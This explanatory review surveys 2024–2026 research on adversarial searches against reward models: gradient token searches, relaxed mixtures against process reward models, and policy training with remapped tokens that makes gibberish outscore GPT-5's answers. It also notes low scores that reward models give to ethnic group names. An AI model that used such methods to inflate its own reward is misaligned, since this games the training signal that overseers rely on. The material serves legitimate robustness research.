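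The word "Jews" appears in two of the six lowest short answers, "pgfplots Jews" for "greatest" and "autogui Jews" for "worst", and "jewish" appears in a third. ("pgfplots" and "autogui" come from the names of software packages.) None of these tokens is among the model's 22 lowest for "greatest" on its own, so the low score comes from the combination.

Three appearances on a list of six aren't independent evidence, because they come from one reward model, closely related questions and the same search method, which will tend to shortlist the same tokens each time. The exhaustive search gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on a shortlist. When the team added the scores for "best" and "worst", "Jews" had the lowest total of all the shared tokens for this model. It was also among the 20 lowest for the Llama 3B model from the same developer.

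Which groups score lowest varies between models. For the model that ranked second on RewardBench, the 20 lowest totals included those for "Palestinian", "Aboriginal" and "Tibetan". The tendency to score the names of peoples very low is therefore fairly general. The team's explanation is that such words occur mostly in rejected training responses. The multi-token results don't test this, because a group's name next to a software name isn't a statement about anyone.

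### How much the searches establish

Christian's team describes the multi-token work as a "proof-of-concept". It covers only one reward model, the smallest of the ten, and five questions about the best, greatest or worst thing ever. The published tables list two results for each extreme.

For "What is the best thing ever?", the two upward searches ended at 9.680 and 9.336, and the two downward searches at −16.969 and −16.250. The worse result in each pair can't be the true extreme, and the better one may not be either. Both downward searches ended in code, although one started from words the model scores highly, including "LOVE", "felicity" and "bliss", and the other started from x's. This makes it less likely that the code is just a product of the starting string.

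Scoring the answers found for one question as answers to another could reveal more cases where the search missed a better answer. The team found that the model's one-token scores for "best" and "greatest" are highly correlated, so `** LIFE.` might do well on both. If it scored above 8.297 on the "best" question, the search there would have missed a better three-token answer. The paper doesn't report this check, which takes a single forward pass.

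The paper's introduction says that GCG generalises the findings about biases and asymmetries to longer sequences, but its limitations section says that the team didn't formally test its key hypotheses on them. The second statement is more reliable, because a few extreme responses can't show how scores are distributed. Checking whether three-token scores also have their longer tail on the high side requires their average and standard deviation. A random sample of 10,000 would estimate both well and take about ten seconds at 1,000 scores a second.

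### From tokens to text and back

A sequence of tokens that GCG finds may change when converted to text and back. Suppose the search puts a token for "LO" next to a token for "VE", and the reward model gives the pair a score of 9. The pair becomes the text "LOVE", which the tokenizer converts back to a single token that scores about 4.6.

The same could happen to "endphpsetVerticalGroup/*". The printed string has no spaces to mark the boundaries between its three tokens, so the tokenizer's merging rules might split it into different ones.

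The *nanoGCG* software has an option to prevent this, which its documentation lists as on by default. It converts each candidate to text, tokenizes the text again, and discards the candidate if the tokens have changed. If the published runs used this option, their results should stay the same after this conversion, at least when the answer stands alone. But a reward model normally receives the answer inside a template that marks where the user's question ends and the answer begins. If the template puts a line break before the answer and the answer also starts with a line break, the tokenizer may merge the two into one token.

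Some programs turn the written form of the start-of-text marker back into the control token, while others treat it as ordinary characters or remove it, so the long answers that contain this marker could get quite different scores in different programs. These answers are also very unlike anything a language model would write, because the marker normally occurs only once, at the beginning.

Christian's team warns that some strings in its tables may not match the tokens the search found, because the typesetting software altered spaces and non-Latin characters. The table of single tokens gives each token's ID, but the tables of longer responses give only text. Other researchers could check the scores exactly if those tables included the IDs too.

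A sequence that no text produces is still a legitimate result when describing the reward model as a function of token sequences, but only the score after retokenizing counts when searching for text that would fool the model. Zhang and colleagues converted their sequences to text and tokenized that text again before scoring, so their scores apply to text.

### Testing the search where the answer is known

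The obvious way to check GCG is to run it on one-token answers, because the exhaustive search has already found the single tokens that score highest and lowest. Christian's team doesn't report such a test in its paper, but it has published the output data from its one-token analyses of the ten reward models.

When the response is one token long, every token is one swap away from every other, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum. If it fails to reach "LOVE", the cause must be how it picks candidates. The test therefore isolates GCG's first-order estimate, which Li and colleagues found unreliable.

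The number of tokens GCG scores before it finds the best one shows how much the gradient helps. The number of successes alone would be misleading, because a search that records which tokens it has scored and tries 512 new ones at each step covers all 256,000 in 500 steps, so it is bound to find the best one. Trying tokens in random order takes 128,000 on average, so the gradient would be a good guide if GCG needed 2,000 but would contribute very little if it needed 100,000.

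A more thorough version uses every token as a starting point. One forward and one backward pass per token would show where the estimate ranks "LOVE" from each start, and so how often a shortlist of 256 would include it. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so at 1,000 forward passes a second, testing every token would take about 13 minutes. The exhaustive search and GCG should use the same number format. Because the scores of the two "LOVE" tokens are only one rounding step apart, finding either should count as success.

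A search that fails this test can't be trusted with longer answers. Passing it isn't enough, because longer answers do have local optima. A second calibration could test how the search handles those by restricting the vocabulary. A list of 1,000 tokens allows a million pairs, which one machine can score in 17 minutes, and GCG can then search the same list for the best pair. With a list of 100 tokens, the machine can score every triple in the same time. If the list included asterisks, full stops, common nouns and some code, it would allow the kinds of combination that produced the extremes above.

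Researchers could easily repeat both tests on other reward models. Christian and colleagues released the code for exhaustive one-token search, and copies of the reward models they trained, for their 2026 study of what reward models inherit from their base models.

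## 2026: replacing tokens by mixtures, tested on models that grade reasoning

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) changes one token at a time. In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues instead used relaxation, which replaces each token with an adjustable mixture of tokens and changes every position at once. They tested it on three process reward models, which grade mathematical reasoning step by step. On one, adding 100 tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.237 to 0.954 out of 1. On the other two, the search had little or no effect, either because those models are more robust or because the search was too weak.

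### How process reward models score a solution

Each step's score is between 0 and 1, and its meaning depends on the training data. If people or a strong language model labeled each step as right or wrong, the score estimates how likely the step is to be correct. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A score trained on these counts estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step.

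To rank whole solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three ways to do this: take the last step's score, the lowest score or the average score. Suppose the four steps of a flawed solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, and someone adds a meaningless fifth step that the model scores at 0.95.

| Rule | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.2 | 0.95 |
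| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.59 |

These models process text from left to right, so text at the end can't change the scores of earlier steps. Adding text there therefore never helps under the minimum rule, but it can determine the whole result under the last-step rule.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the last-step rule picked better solutions for models trained by Monte Carlo estimation, while the minimum or product of the scores worked better for models trained on judgments of each step. Tiwari's team used the last step for two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, built by Zhang and Zheng's team at Alibaba.

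### From tokens to mixtures

The relaxed search for k extra tokens works as follows:

1. At each of the k positions, give every token in the vocabulary a probability.
2. Multiply each token's embedding by its probability and add up the results. Feed this mixed embedding to the network as if it belonged to a real token.
3. Compute the score and its gradient, then adjust all the probabilities at all the positions to raise the score.
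4. Repeat, with a growing penalty on mixtures that spread their probability over many tokens.
5. At the end, keep only the most probable token at each position.

Steps 3 and 4 together maximise

average score − λ · Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(pᵢ) = −Σᵥ pᵢ,ᵥ log pᵢ,ᵥ.

Here pᵢ,ᵥ is the probability of token v at position i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. H is the entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and about 11.9 when 150,000 tokens do.

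Tiwari and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. If each of 100 positions were split equally between two tokens, the penalty would be 0.007 at the start and 6.9 at the end. The score can't exceed 1, so the search can mix tokens early on with almost no penalty, but by the end it has to settle on one token per position even if that lowers the score.

The team also used the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities at each step so that the search tries varied mixtures. Lowering a setting called the temperature brings each mixture closer to a single token but makes the gradients more erratic. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which describes the method and this trade-off, recommends starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually. Tiwari's team list a single temperature of 1.0, leaving the entropy penalty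 to push the mixtures toward single tokens.

Relaxation needs far fewer passes than GCG. For eight solutions, 1,000 steps take 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes. Over the same 1,000 steps, GCG with 512 candidates per step would take about 4 million forward passes to test each candidate on all eight solutions. Relaxation can also change many tokens at once, so it may get past points where no single swap helps.

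### What rounding can lose

Unlike GCG, relaxation scores mixtures until the last step, and a mixture can score well when none of its main ingredients does.

In the earlier example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3 and the score 2x − x², a mixture of two-thirds of the token at 0 and one-third of the token at 3 has the embedding 1, which gets the highest possible score of 1. Rounding the mixture to its more probable token gives the token at 0, which scores 0. The entropy penalty doesn't fix this, because it pushes the mixture towards the token at 0, which already has the most weight. The token at 1 would score 1, but it has no weight in the mixture.

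*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) warns that a relaxation that is too loose can considerably reduce performance when one switches to discrete choices. One safeguard is to round during the search as well as at the end. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) rounded the mixtures to real tokens after every step, scored the result, and returned the best rounded sequence from the whole run.

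Tiwari and colleagues plotted the score and the entropy together for Skywork 1.5B. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.95 while the entropy fell, which they interpreted as successful conversion to discrete tokens. If the entropy was close to zero when the score peaked, rounding the mixtures to single tokens would have changed little.

Optimising a single embedding without requiring it to match any token raised Skywork 1.5B's average score substantially, while a single token from the vocabulary raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the restriction to real tokens.

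### Results on competition problems

The test problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The team optimised one string to raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from 2024, then added it to eight solutions to problems from 2025. They put the string at the end for the Skywork models, but between the question and the solution for Qwen, because later text can't raise a minimum set by an earlier step.

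Each cell gives the average score for 2024 and then for 2025. Where there are added tokens, the 2024 figure is the best score from the search.

| Added tokens | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237, 0.305 | 0.287, 0.320 | 0.658, 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.289, 0.335 | 0.222, 0.261 | 0.355, 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.576, 0.529 | 0.352, 0.389 | 0.354, 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.954, 0.924 | 0.346, 0.377 | 0.437, 0.245 |

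The result for Skywork 1.5B is clear despite the small sample. The string worked almost as well on new problems, so it didn't depend on details of the eight solutions used to find it. The changes for Skywork 7B on the 2025 problems, at most 0.07 in either direction, are much harder to interpret with only eight solutions. Qwen's scores aren't comparable with Skywork's, because Qwen is trained to score the correctness of steps and Skywork is trained to score the chance of success.

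The strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork 1.5B matches patterns of fluent writing instead of checking the logic. But a hundred such tokens in a row are not fluent writing, even though connecting words often come before a conclusion. Scoring 100 copies of "Therefore" would show whether connecting words alone are enough to produce the score or the model responds to a particular combination.

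### How wide the high-scoring regions are

A high score is easier to exploit if similar sequences score highly too. To measure this, Tiwari's team varied the added sequence around the optimised one, plotted the score as a surface, and computed the volume under it. They did the same around a random sequence. For Skywork 1.5B with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.495 around the optimised sequence and 0.689 around the random one. With a single token, the two volumes were almost the same (1.057 and 1.017).

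Volume depends on height as well as width, so a tall, narrow peak can have the same volume as a low plateau. The larger volumes are therefore not necessarily the wide, stable peaks the team calls them. The largest volume in the table, 1.570, is for Qwen with 100 tokens, where the score was only 0.437. If the plots cover equal ranges, Qwen's surface must be much flatter than Skywork 1.5B's.

A surface also shows changes in only two directions, while 100 tokens can vary in vastly more. A more useful measure for someone editing real text would be the share of random single-token swaps that leave the score above, say, 0.9. A thousand swaps on each of the eight solutions would take 8,000 forward passes, as many as the original search.

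### Robust models or a weak search

Tiwari and colleagues attribute Skywork 7B's partial resistance to its size, suggesting that larger models have more distributed representations. Their explanation is based on one pair of models, and other evidence on size is mixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG against text classifiers of many sizes. On film reviews, it fooled the smallest almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The success rate rose smoothly with more computation, so a larger model that resists 1,000 steps may be fooled by a longer search.

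The team attributes Qwen's result to the minimum rule, under which raising one step's score pushes others down. The rule does make the task harder, because a string has to improve every low-scoring step at once. *Stop Summation* gives this explanation some independent support, reporting that training on the minimum of future step scores instead of their sum significantly reduces exploitation of process reward models.

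Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, also found that the Qwen model's scores are easy to inflate, using a different set-up. They added redundant steps to solutions without changing whether the answer was right, and 47.6% of the solutions gained more than 10% in score. They averaged the step scores, and an average rises whenever the new steps score above it. A minimum can't rise that way, which suggests that any robustness depends on the scoring rule as well as the model.

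But Qwen differed from the Skywork models in more than the rule. It is much better at finding mistakes. On a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step, Zhang and Zheng's team report scores of 73.5 out of 100 for Qwen, 42.1 for Skywork 7B and 36.4 for Skywork 1.5B. The added tokens were also further from the steps whose scores they had to change. Distance mattered in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), which searched for text that would make language models produce a chosen phrase. With Meta's LLaMA, the ARCA search succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the question and 2% when they came before it. Repeating the Qwen search with only the rule changed would isolate the effect of the minimum.

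The other possibility is that the search was too weak. Qwen's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, although the search was meant to raise it. The search always had to insert 100 tokens, so it couldn't fall back on the original input and its 0.658, and unsuitable tokens lower the score. Even Skywork 1.5B started at 0.11 with unoptimised tokens, below its 0.237 without any. A search that found nothing useful would therefore also end below the baseline.

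On Qwen, the volume around random tokens fell from 1.420 with one token to 0.421 with 100, while the volume around optimised tokens stayed high. So the search seems to have undone much of the damage that random tokens cause, without finding a string that does better than adding nothing. A simple comparison would be inserting 100 line breaks, or a harmless remark of that length. If the score stayed near 0.658, the search would have missed a better string that is easy to write by hand.

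Relaxed searches also vary greatly in strength. In one comparison by Geisler's team, their search succeeded within a minute 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an older Gumbel-Softmax search. Tiwari's team list one set of hyperparameters and one random seed, so the settings may simply have worked less well for the 7B models than for Skywork 1.5B.

### Why a failed search gives no upper bound

As with GCG, the best score found is only a lower bound on the maximum. If the result for Skywork 7B holds after the mixtures are rounded to tokens, some 100-token string gives the eight solutions an average score of at least 0.346, but another string could still reach 0.99. Ruling that out would take an exhaustive search or a proof, and neither is feasible at this length.

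Qwen can be exploited, since the near-empty responses from the same paper's policy training scored 1.0. But those responses replaced the whole solution, so they don't show how much a string inserted before a flawed solution could raise its score.

Researchers can measure how often a search fails when a solution exists. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes running the search on a modified model that is certain to have a weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* applied the idea to text. It used brute force to find rare outputs that some prompt would make GPT-2 produce, then tested whether two gradient-based searches could find prompts that produce them. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases, and GBDA, the older Gumbel-Softmax search in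 Geisler's comparison, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. GBDA has no entropy penalty, so Tiwari's version may do better, but these figures show that a failed search can be weak evidence that no solution exists.

An exhaustive one-token search could check relaxation's results on the reward models themselves, as it could for GCG. Trying all of the roughly 150,000 tokens on eight solutions takes 1.2 million scores. At 100 trillion operations a second, that is about three minutes for Skywork 7B, because the token comes last and the computation for everything before it can be cached. For Qwen, where the solution follows the token, it would take about a day if solutions average 500 tokens. The best score the search finds for Skywork 7B could then be compared with the 0.222 that relaxation found.

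Another check needs even less compute: take the string that raised Skywork 1.5B's score to 0.954, append it to the same eight solutions, and score them with Skywork 7B. This takes eight forward passes, and an average above 0.352 would show that the search on Skywork 7B had missed a better string.

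## 2026: training a language model to find high-scoring gibberish

GCG and relaxation both use the reward model's gradients to improve a single string. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a language model to write high-scoring strings, using only the reward model's scores. The November 2026 revision of their paper covers two reward models, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Both reward models scored the gibberish above GPT-5's answers more than 90% of the time.

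### Why training normally stays within readable text

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise the score, but the policy learns only from its own responses, which limits its search for extreme ones. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) says this kind of training "modifies behavior where the current model actually visits".

A policy that starts as a chat model almost never writes gibberish. Suppose it gives out-of-place tokens a combined probability of 0.1% at every position. The chance of 20 such tokens in a row is then 10⁻⁶⁰, so a training run with a million responses wouldn't include such a sequence. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls responses outside the starting model's likely outputs "practically unreachable via sampling".

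The policy could still drift towards gibberish, because each update changes which responses are likely, but only if the score kept rising along the way. Slightly broken text probably scores lower than good text. If so, training would not push the policy towards gibberish, even if some gibberish scores much higher. A KL penalty would also discourage the drift. The policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained to exploit process reward models wrote natural-looking text, even though training rewarded only the score.

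Showing the policy some high-scoring gibberish from another search is not enough either. *MInTRL* (2026) describes a way to train on responses in which an outside source has corrected a few tokens. This lets the policy learn from responses it would rarely write, but according to the paper, it may not learn reliably from a response that is too improbable.

### Remapping the tokens

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to let the policy write what it normally writes, and to replace every token with a different one before the reward model receives it. The replacements follow a fixed table. Here is one for a vocabulary of six tokens:

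| The policy writes | The reward model receives |
|---|---|
| the | groot |
| dog | )); |
| ran | _headers |
| _headers | the |
| )); | dog |
| groot | ran |

When the policy writes "the dog ran", the reward model receives "groot )); _headers". The policy can therefore explore gibberish while writing text to which it assigns high probability.

In principle, this table doesn't let the policy reach any new strings. The reward model would still receive "the dog ran" if the policy wrote "_headers )); groot", but the policy almost never writes that. The remapping moves the search from readable text to a region of gibberish, and in practice the policy can no longer reach readable text.

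The researchers tried two mappings. The first is a random permutation, like the one in the table above. The policy and the reward model share a tokenizer, and a random shuffle of the vocabulary determines which token replaces which. For the Qwen-based reward model, the shuffle left certain special tokens unchanged.

The second mapping, which Zhang and colleagues call identity token mapping, uses a policy and a reward model with different tokenizers. The program passes each token's number to the reward model unchanged. The number stands for different text in the reward model's vocabulary, so the mapping needs no shuffle. With the Qwen-based reward model, the policy was Llama-3.1-8B for this mapping and Qwen3-8B for the permutation.

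### The training loop

Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy receives an ordinary prompt and writes eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens each.
2. A program replaces every token according to the fixed mapping.
3. The reward model's tokenizer decodes the new tokens into text.
4. The reward model scores each text as a response to the original prompt.
5. Group relative policy optimisation compares the eight scores and adjusts the policy, making the tokens it wrote in the better responses more probable.

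Only the differences between scores within a group affect training, so the policy can improve even when all its scores are very low. If seven responses score −18 and one scores −17, training reinforces the one at −17, even though people would consider all eight worthless.

The update needs the gradient of the policy's probabilities, but not of the score. The reward model can therefore run on someone else's computer, as long as it returns a number for each text. Zhang and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, so the policy could move any distance from its starting point to raise its score.

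At the start of training, the scores averaged about −17 for the Llama-based reward model and −15 for the Qwen-based one. For the Llama-based model, the average rose slowly over the first 500 steps and then quickly. Both runs passed the average score of GPT-5's answers within 1,500 steps. Anyone who stopped the Llama run after 500 steps might have concluded that the reward model was robust.

### Results on two reward models

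The researchers trained each policy on 10,000 prompts and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses per prompt. The target reward models were Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. For comparison, each reward model also scored GPT-5's answers to the test prompts and strings of random tokens. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

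| | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Identity mapping | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Random permutation | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

The best average for the Llama-based model is 26 points above GPT-5's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, taken literally, that lead means odds of about 260 billion to one that a judge would prefer the gibberish. For the Qwen-based model, the largest lead is 8.7 points, or odds of about 6,000 to one.

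The permutation failed more often on the Qwen-based model, but mostly on a few prompts. Of its 800 responses, 743 scored higher than GPT-5's answers. All eight responses failed on six prompts, accounting for 48 of the 57 failures. The eight responses to a prompt had similar scores, with the lowest averaging 14.04 and the highest 15.49. The scores of GPT-5's answers varied much more, and two published examples scored 18.50 and 14.38. The failures therefore probably came on prompts where GPT-5's answer scored unusually high.

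The strings are highly repetitive. Those for the Qwen-based model mix Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and pieces of code such as "assertNotNull" and "LoginPage". One scored 15.56 as a reply to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog.

Christian and colleagues found that a similar piece of code, ".assertFalse", was the lowest-scoring single token for their Llama 3B model, though the model, prompt and response length were different.

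With the identity mapping, the strings for the Llama-based model were mostly reserved tokens, which Llama's developers set aside for future use, along with short fragments of text. Reserved tokens probably almost never appear in the reward model's training data, so training would not have taught it to score them low. Deleting them from a response and scoring the rest would show how much they contribute to the score. If the score depended on them, a developer could block these particular strings by removing reserved tokens from every response before scoring it.

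### Ruling out simpler explanations

Strangeness alone does not explain the high scores, because random tokens score poorly. On the Llama-based model, even the best of eight random strings for a prompt scored only −2.33 on average.

On the Qwen-based model, eight of the 800 random strings (1%) scored higher than GPT-5's answers. All eight could be responses to a single prompt for which GPT-5's answer scored very low.

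A second possibility is that remapped language has some property that reward models score highly, such as grammatical patterns, which survive when each token is consistently replaced by another. To test this, Zhang and colleagues scored remapped responses from the policy before any training. These averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, almost 15 points below random tokens, so the high scores come from the training and not from remapping by itself.

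It is less clear why remapped text scores so far below random tokens. Ordinary writing uses a few words very often, so the remapped version repeats a few odd tokens, and the reward model may score repetition low. If so, it is surprising that the trained policies' strings are repetitive too. Shuffling the tokens in an untrained response would separate the effect of their frequency from that of their order.

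Neither control tests whether the policy adapts its gibberish to the prompt. It might have learned a single pattern that scores well after any question. Taking one response to each of the 100 test prompts and scoring it as an answer to the other 99 prompts would show whether it did. This would require about 10,000 scores, or roughly an hour for a model of this size at the 100 trillion operations a second assumed earlier.

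### A jump near the maximum length

To see how the score builds up, Zhang and colleagues cut the responses off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. Both reward models gave low or negative scores to responses cut to fewer than 1,024 tokens. The Llama-based model gave only about +7 at 1,792 tokens but more than +30 at the full 2,048, so the last eighth of the response added more than 23 points.

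A search limited to short responses can't find these strings. Christian's team looked for strings of up to about 19 tokens, and Tiwari's team added at most 100. A search that built long responses in stages, keeping only the highest-scoring beginnings, would probably fail too, because the beginnings of these responses score badly.

The researchers suggest that the reward models' scoring fails in a way that depends on length. The policy may also have put something important at the end of its responses. During training, the reward model scored only whole responses, so the policy had no reason to make the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves. The reward model also computes its score from the numbers at the last position, where the final tokens might have more influence than earlier ones. But the responses repeat the same few fragments, so the last 256 tokens may not differ much from those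 before them.

Removing the first 256 tokens instead of the last 256 would help separate the two explanations. If the shorter length caused the drop, the score should fall just as sharply. If the score stays above 30, the drop probably came from losing the ending.

Neither result would show that short gibberish is harmless, because cutting a long string gives a short string that no search has optimised. Training a new policy with a limit of, say, 256 tokens would test this directly. It would take far less compute than the original run, since each response would be an eighth as long.

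### Comparison with greedy coordinate gradient

| | GCG | Training with remapped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the reward model | Its weights, to compute gradients | Its scores |
| Length of the response | Fixed by the starting string | Up to a chosen limit |
| Result | One string | A policy that writes many strings |
| A new prompt | Usually a new search | A new response from the same policy |

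Tiwari and colleagues had sorted attacks on process reward models by the access they need and the kind of text they produce. In their scheme, token searches need gradients and produce unnatural text, while policy training needs only scores and produces natural text. Zhang and colleagues' method produces unnatural text but needs only scores, so anyone who can query a reward model many times could use it to look for high-scoring gibberish.

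Searches that edit a string can also work without gradients. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried to raise a rejected response's score above the chosen one's. Besides gradient-guided swaps, they tested simple edits, such as deleting or duplicating words, and replacements proposed by a separate language model. Each search scored 256 candidates a step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates. They found that with smaller budgets, reward models could seem more robust than they were.

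For short strings, GCG takes much less compute than training a policy. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, used 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a run with those settings would take about 15 minutes on the same chip.

At 2,048 tokens, the chip can score only about three responses a second. GCG replaces one token at a time, so it needs at least 2,048 steps to change every token in its starting string. With 512 candidates a step, that takes about a million scores, or four days, for one prompt.

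Zhang and colleagues trained the policy for 1,500 steps. If each step covered 64 prompts (an assumption), the run needed 768,000 scores, which would take about three days. Writing the responses and updating the policy probably took several times as much computation as the scoring. GCG would then need less computation for one prompt, but separate GCG searches for all 100 test prompts would take more than a year, while the trained policy only has to write a new response to each.

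GCG can also reuse its results to some extent, by optimising one string for several prompts at once. In the 2023 paper, a string optimised on 25 harmful requests made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84 of 100 new ones. If Zhang and colleagues' policies write much the same gibberish for every prompt, a single string optimised this way might do equally well.

### High benchmark rank, high-scoring gibberish

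*RewardBench 2* gives a reward model four answers to a prompt and, in most categories, counts how often the one correct answer gets the highest score. Guessing would give 25%. The Llama-based Skywork model came first with 84.1, and the Qwen-based one came sixth with 78.4. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 86.5 for another version of the Llama-based model, trained on about 40 million preference pairs. In response to these results, a July 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, raised the question of whether reward modelling was now "an essentially solved problem".

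The benchmark has a category for answers that miss the point of the question, and the Llama-based model got 98.4% of those right. But a language model wrote those answers, so they are fluent text about the wrong thing. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, with answers by people or by 20 language models. Neither the people nor the models would produce 2,048 tokens of reserved symbols and broken fragments.

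The benchmark can still be accurate for ordinary answers. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The paper itself concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

The higher-ranked Skywork model wasn't more resistant to gibberish either. The two models score on different scales, but their errors can be compared in units of the gap between the scores of random tokens and GPT-5's answers, which is 20.9 points for the Llama-based model and 16.1 for the Qwen-based one. The best gibberish beat GPT-5 by 1.26 units on the Llama-based model, which ranks higher, and by 0.54 on the Qwen-based one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the search may have worked better on one than on the other.

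More preference data might reduce this weakness. The version Liu and colleagues trained on 40 million preference pairs could score the 800 responses from the permutation run in under five minutes. High scores would show that the extra data hadn't fixed the weakness, but low scores would be harder to interpret, because a new search against that version might find other high-scoring strings.

### How high the scores could go

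Like the results of GCG and relaxation, +43.78 is only a lower bound on the maximum. On the Llama-based model, the permutation run averaged ten points higher than the identity mapping within the same length limit. If the researchers had tried only the identity mapping, they might have mistaken its average of +33.64 for the maximum, since it was nearly double GPT-5's.

The two runs used different policies as well as different mappings, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference. Repeating the permutation with several random shuffles would help, because each shuffle starts the search among different gibberish. If ten shuffles all ended near +44, that would be some evidence that this kind of search can't score much higher.

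GPT-5's answers don't set an upper limit on the score of readable text either. GPT-5 wrote them without trying to raise the reward model's score, and a readable answer optimised for it could score well above +17.48. The results show that gibberish can outscore good answers, but the highest-scoring response may still be readable.

Both reward models come from the same developer and series, so they may share weaknesses that others don't have. Zhang and colleagues searched only for high scores. The same training loop would search for the lowest scores if the sign of the score were reversed, and for the Llama-based model, that search could start from remapped text that already averages −18.15.

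## 2025 to 2026: whether extreme strings matter in training

A reward model's high score for gibberish harms training only if the language model learns to write such gibberish. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. At ordinary strength, the KL penalty for long gibberish is extremely large, but it does much less to prevent very short or empty answers. In several training runs, the model collapsed to answers of a few words or none, and in one it also produced long meaningless text.

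### The case for each side

One argument that any flaw in a reward model matters is that a language model gives every token some probability, so it can in principle write any string. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that group relative policy optimisation amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. A training run can sample hundreds of thousands of responses, so even a rare exploit may come up often enough for training to reinforce it. Christian and colleagues (2026) wrote that the trained policy will most reflect the reward model's highest-scoring tokens.

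The opposing case is that extreme strings don't matter in training, because a policy starts as a language model that would practically never write them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a faster version of GCG to find a 133-token string that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores highly. The chat model Llama 7B-chat would write this string with probability of about e^(−1340), or 10⁻⁵⁸², so no realistic training run would sample it.

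### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises

average score − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started as, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses y that the policy writes.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability ε from response f to response g. The average score changes by ε(r(g) − r(f)), and the penalty changes by λε times the difference between log(π(g)/π₀(g)) and log(π(f)/π₀(f)). At the optimum no such move helps, so the two changes are equal for every pair of responses. That requires r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every response, which gives

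π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

This is the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare language models, with 1/λ in place of their β.

A response's final probability therefore depends on both its score and its starting probability. The highest-scoring response gains the most relative to where it started, but it may still be very improbable at the end. As the penalty weight λ shrinks towards zero, the optimum puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however improbable that response was at the start. This supports those who worry about any flaw in the reward model, because perfect training without a penalty would end up at that response.

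### What a long string costs

Taking logarithms of the formula shows that g ends up more probable than f if

r(g) − r(f) > λ · (log π₀(f) − log π₀(g)).

The logarithms measure improbability in nats. A token with a probability of 37% has an improbability of 1 nat, and one with a probability of 0.7% has an improbability of 5 nats. A response's improbability is the sum of its tokens' improbabilities.

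Suppose the gibberish has 2,048 tokens at 5 nats each, or 10,240 nats in total, and a fluent answer has 500 tokens at 1 nat each, or 500 nats in total. Assume also that the gibberish scores 26.3 points higher, its average lead over GPT-5's answers in Zhang and colleagues' best run. The gibberish is more probable only if λ is below 26.3 / (10,240 − 500), or about 0.0027.

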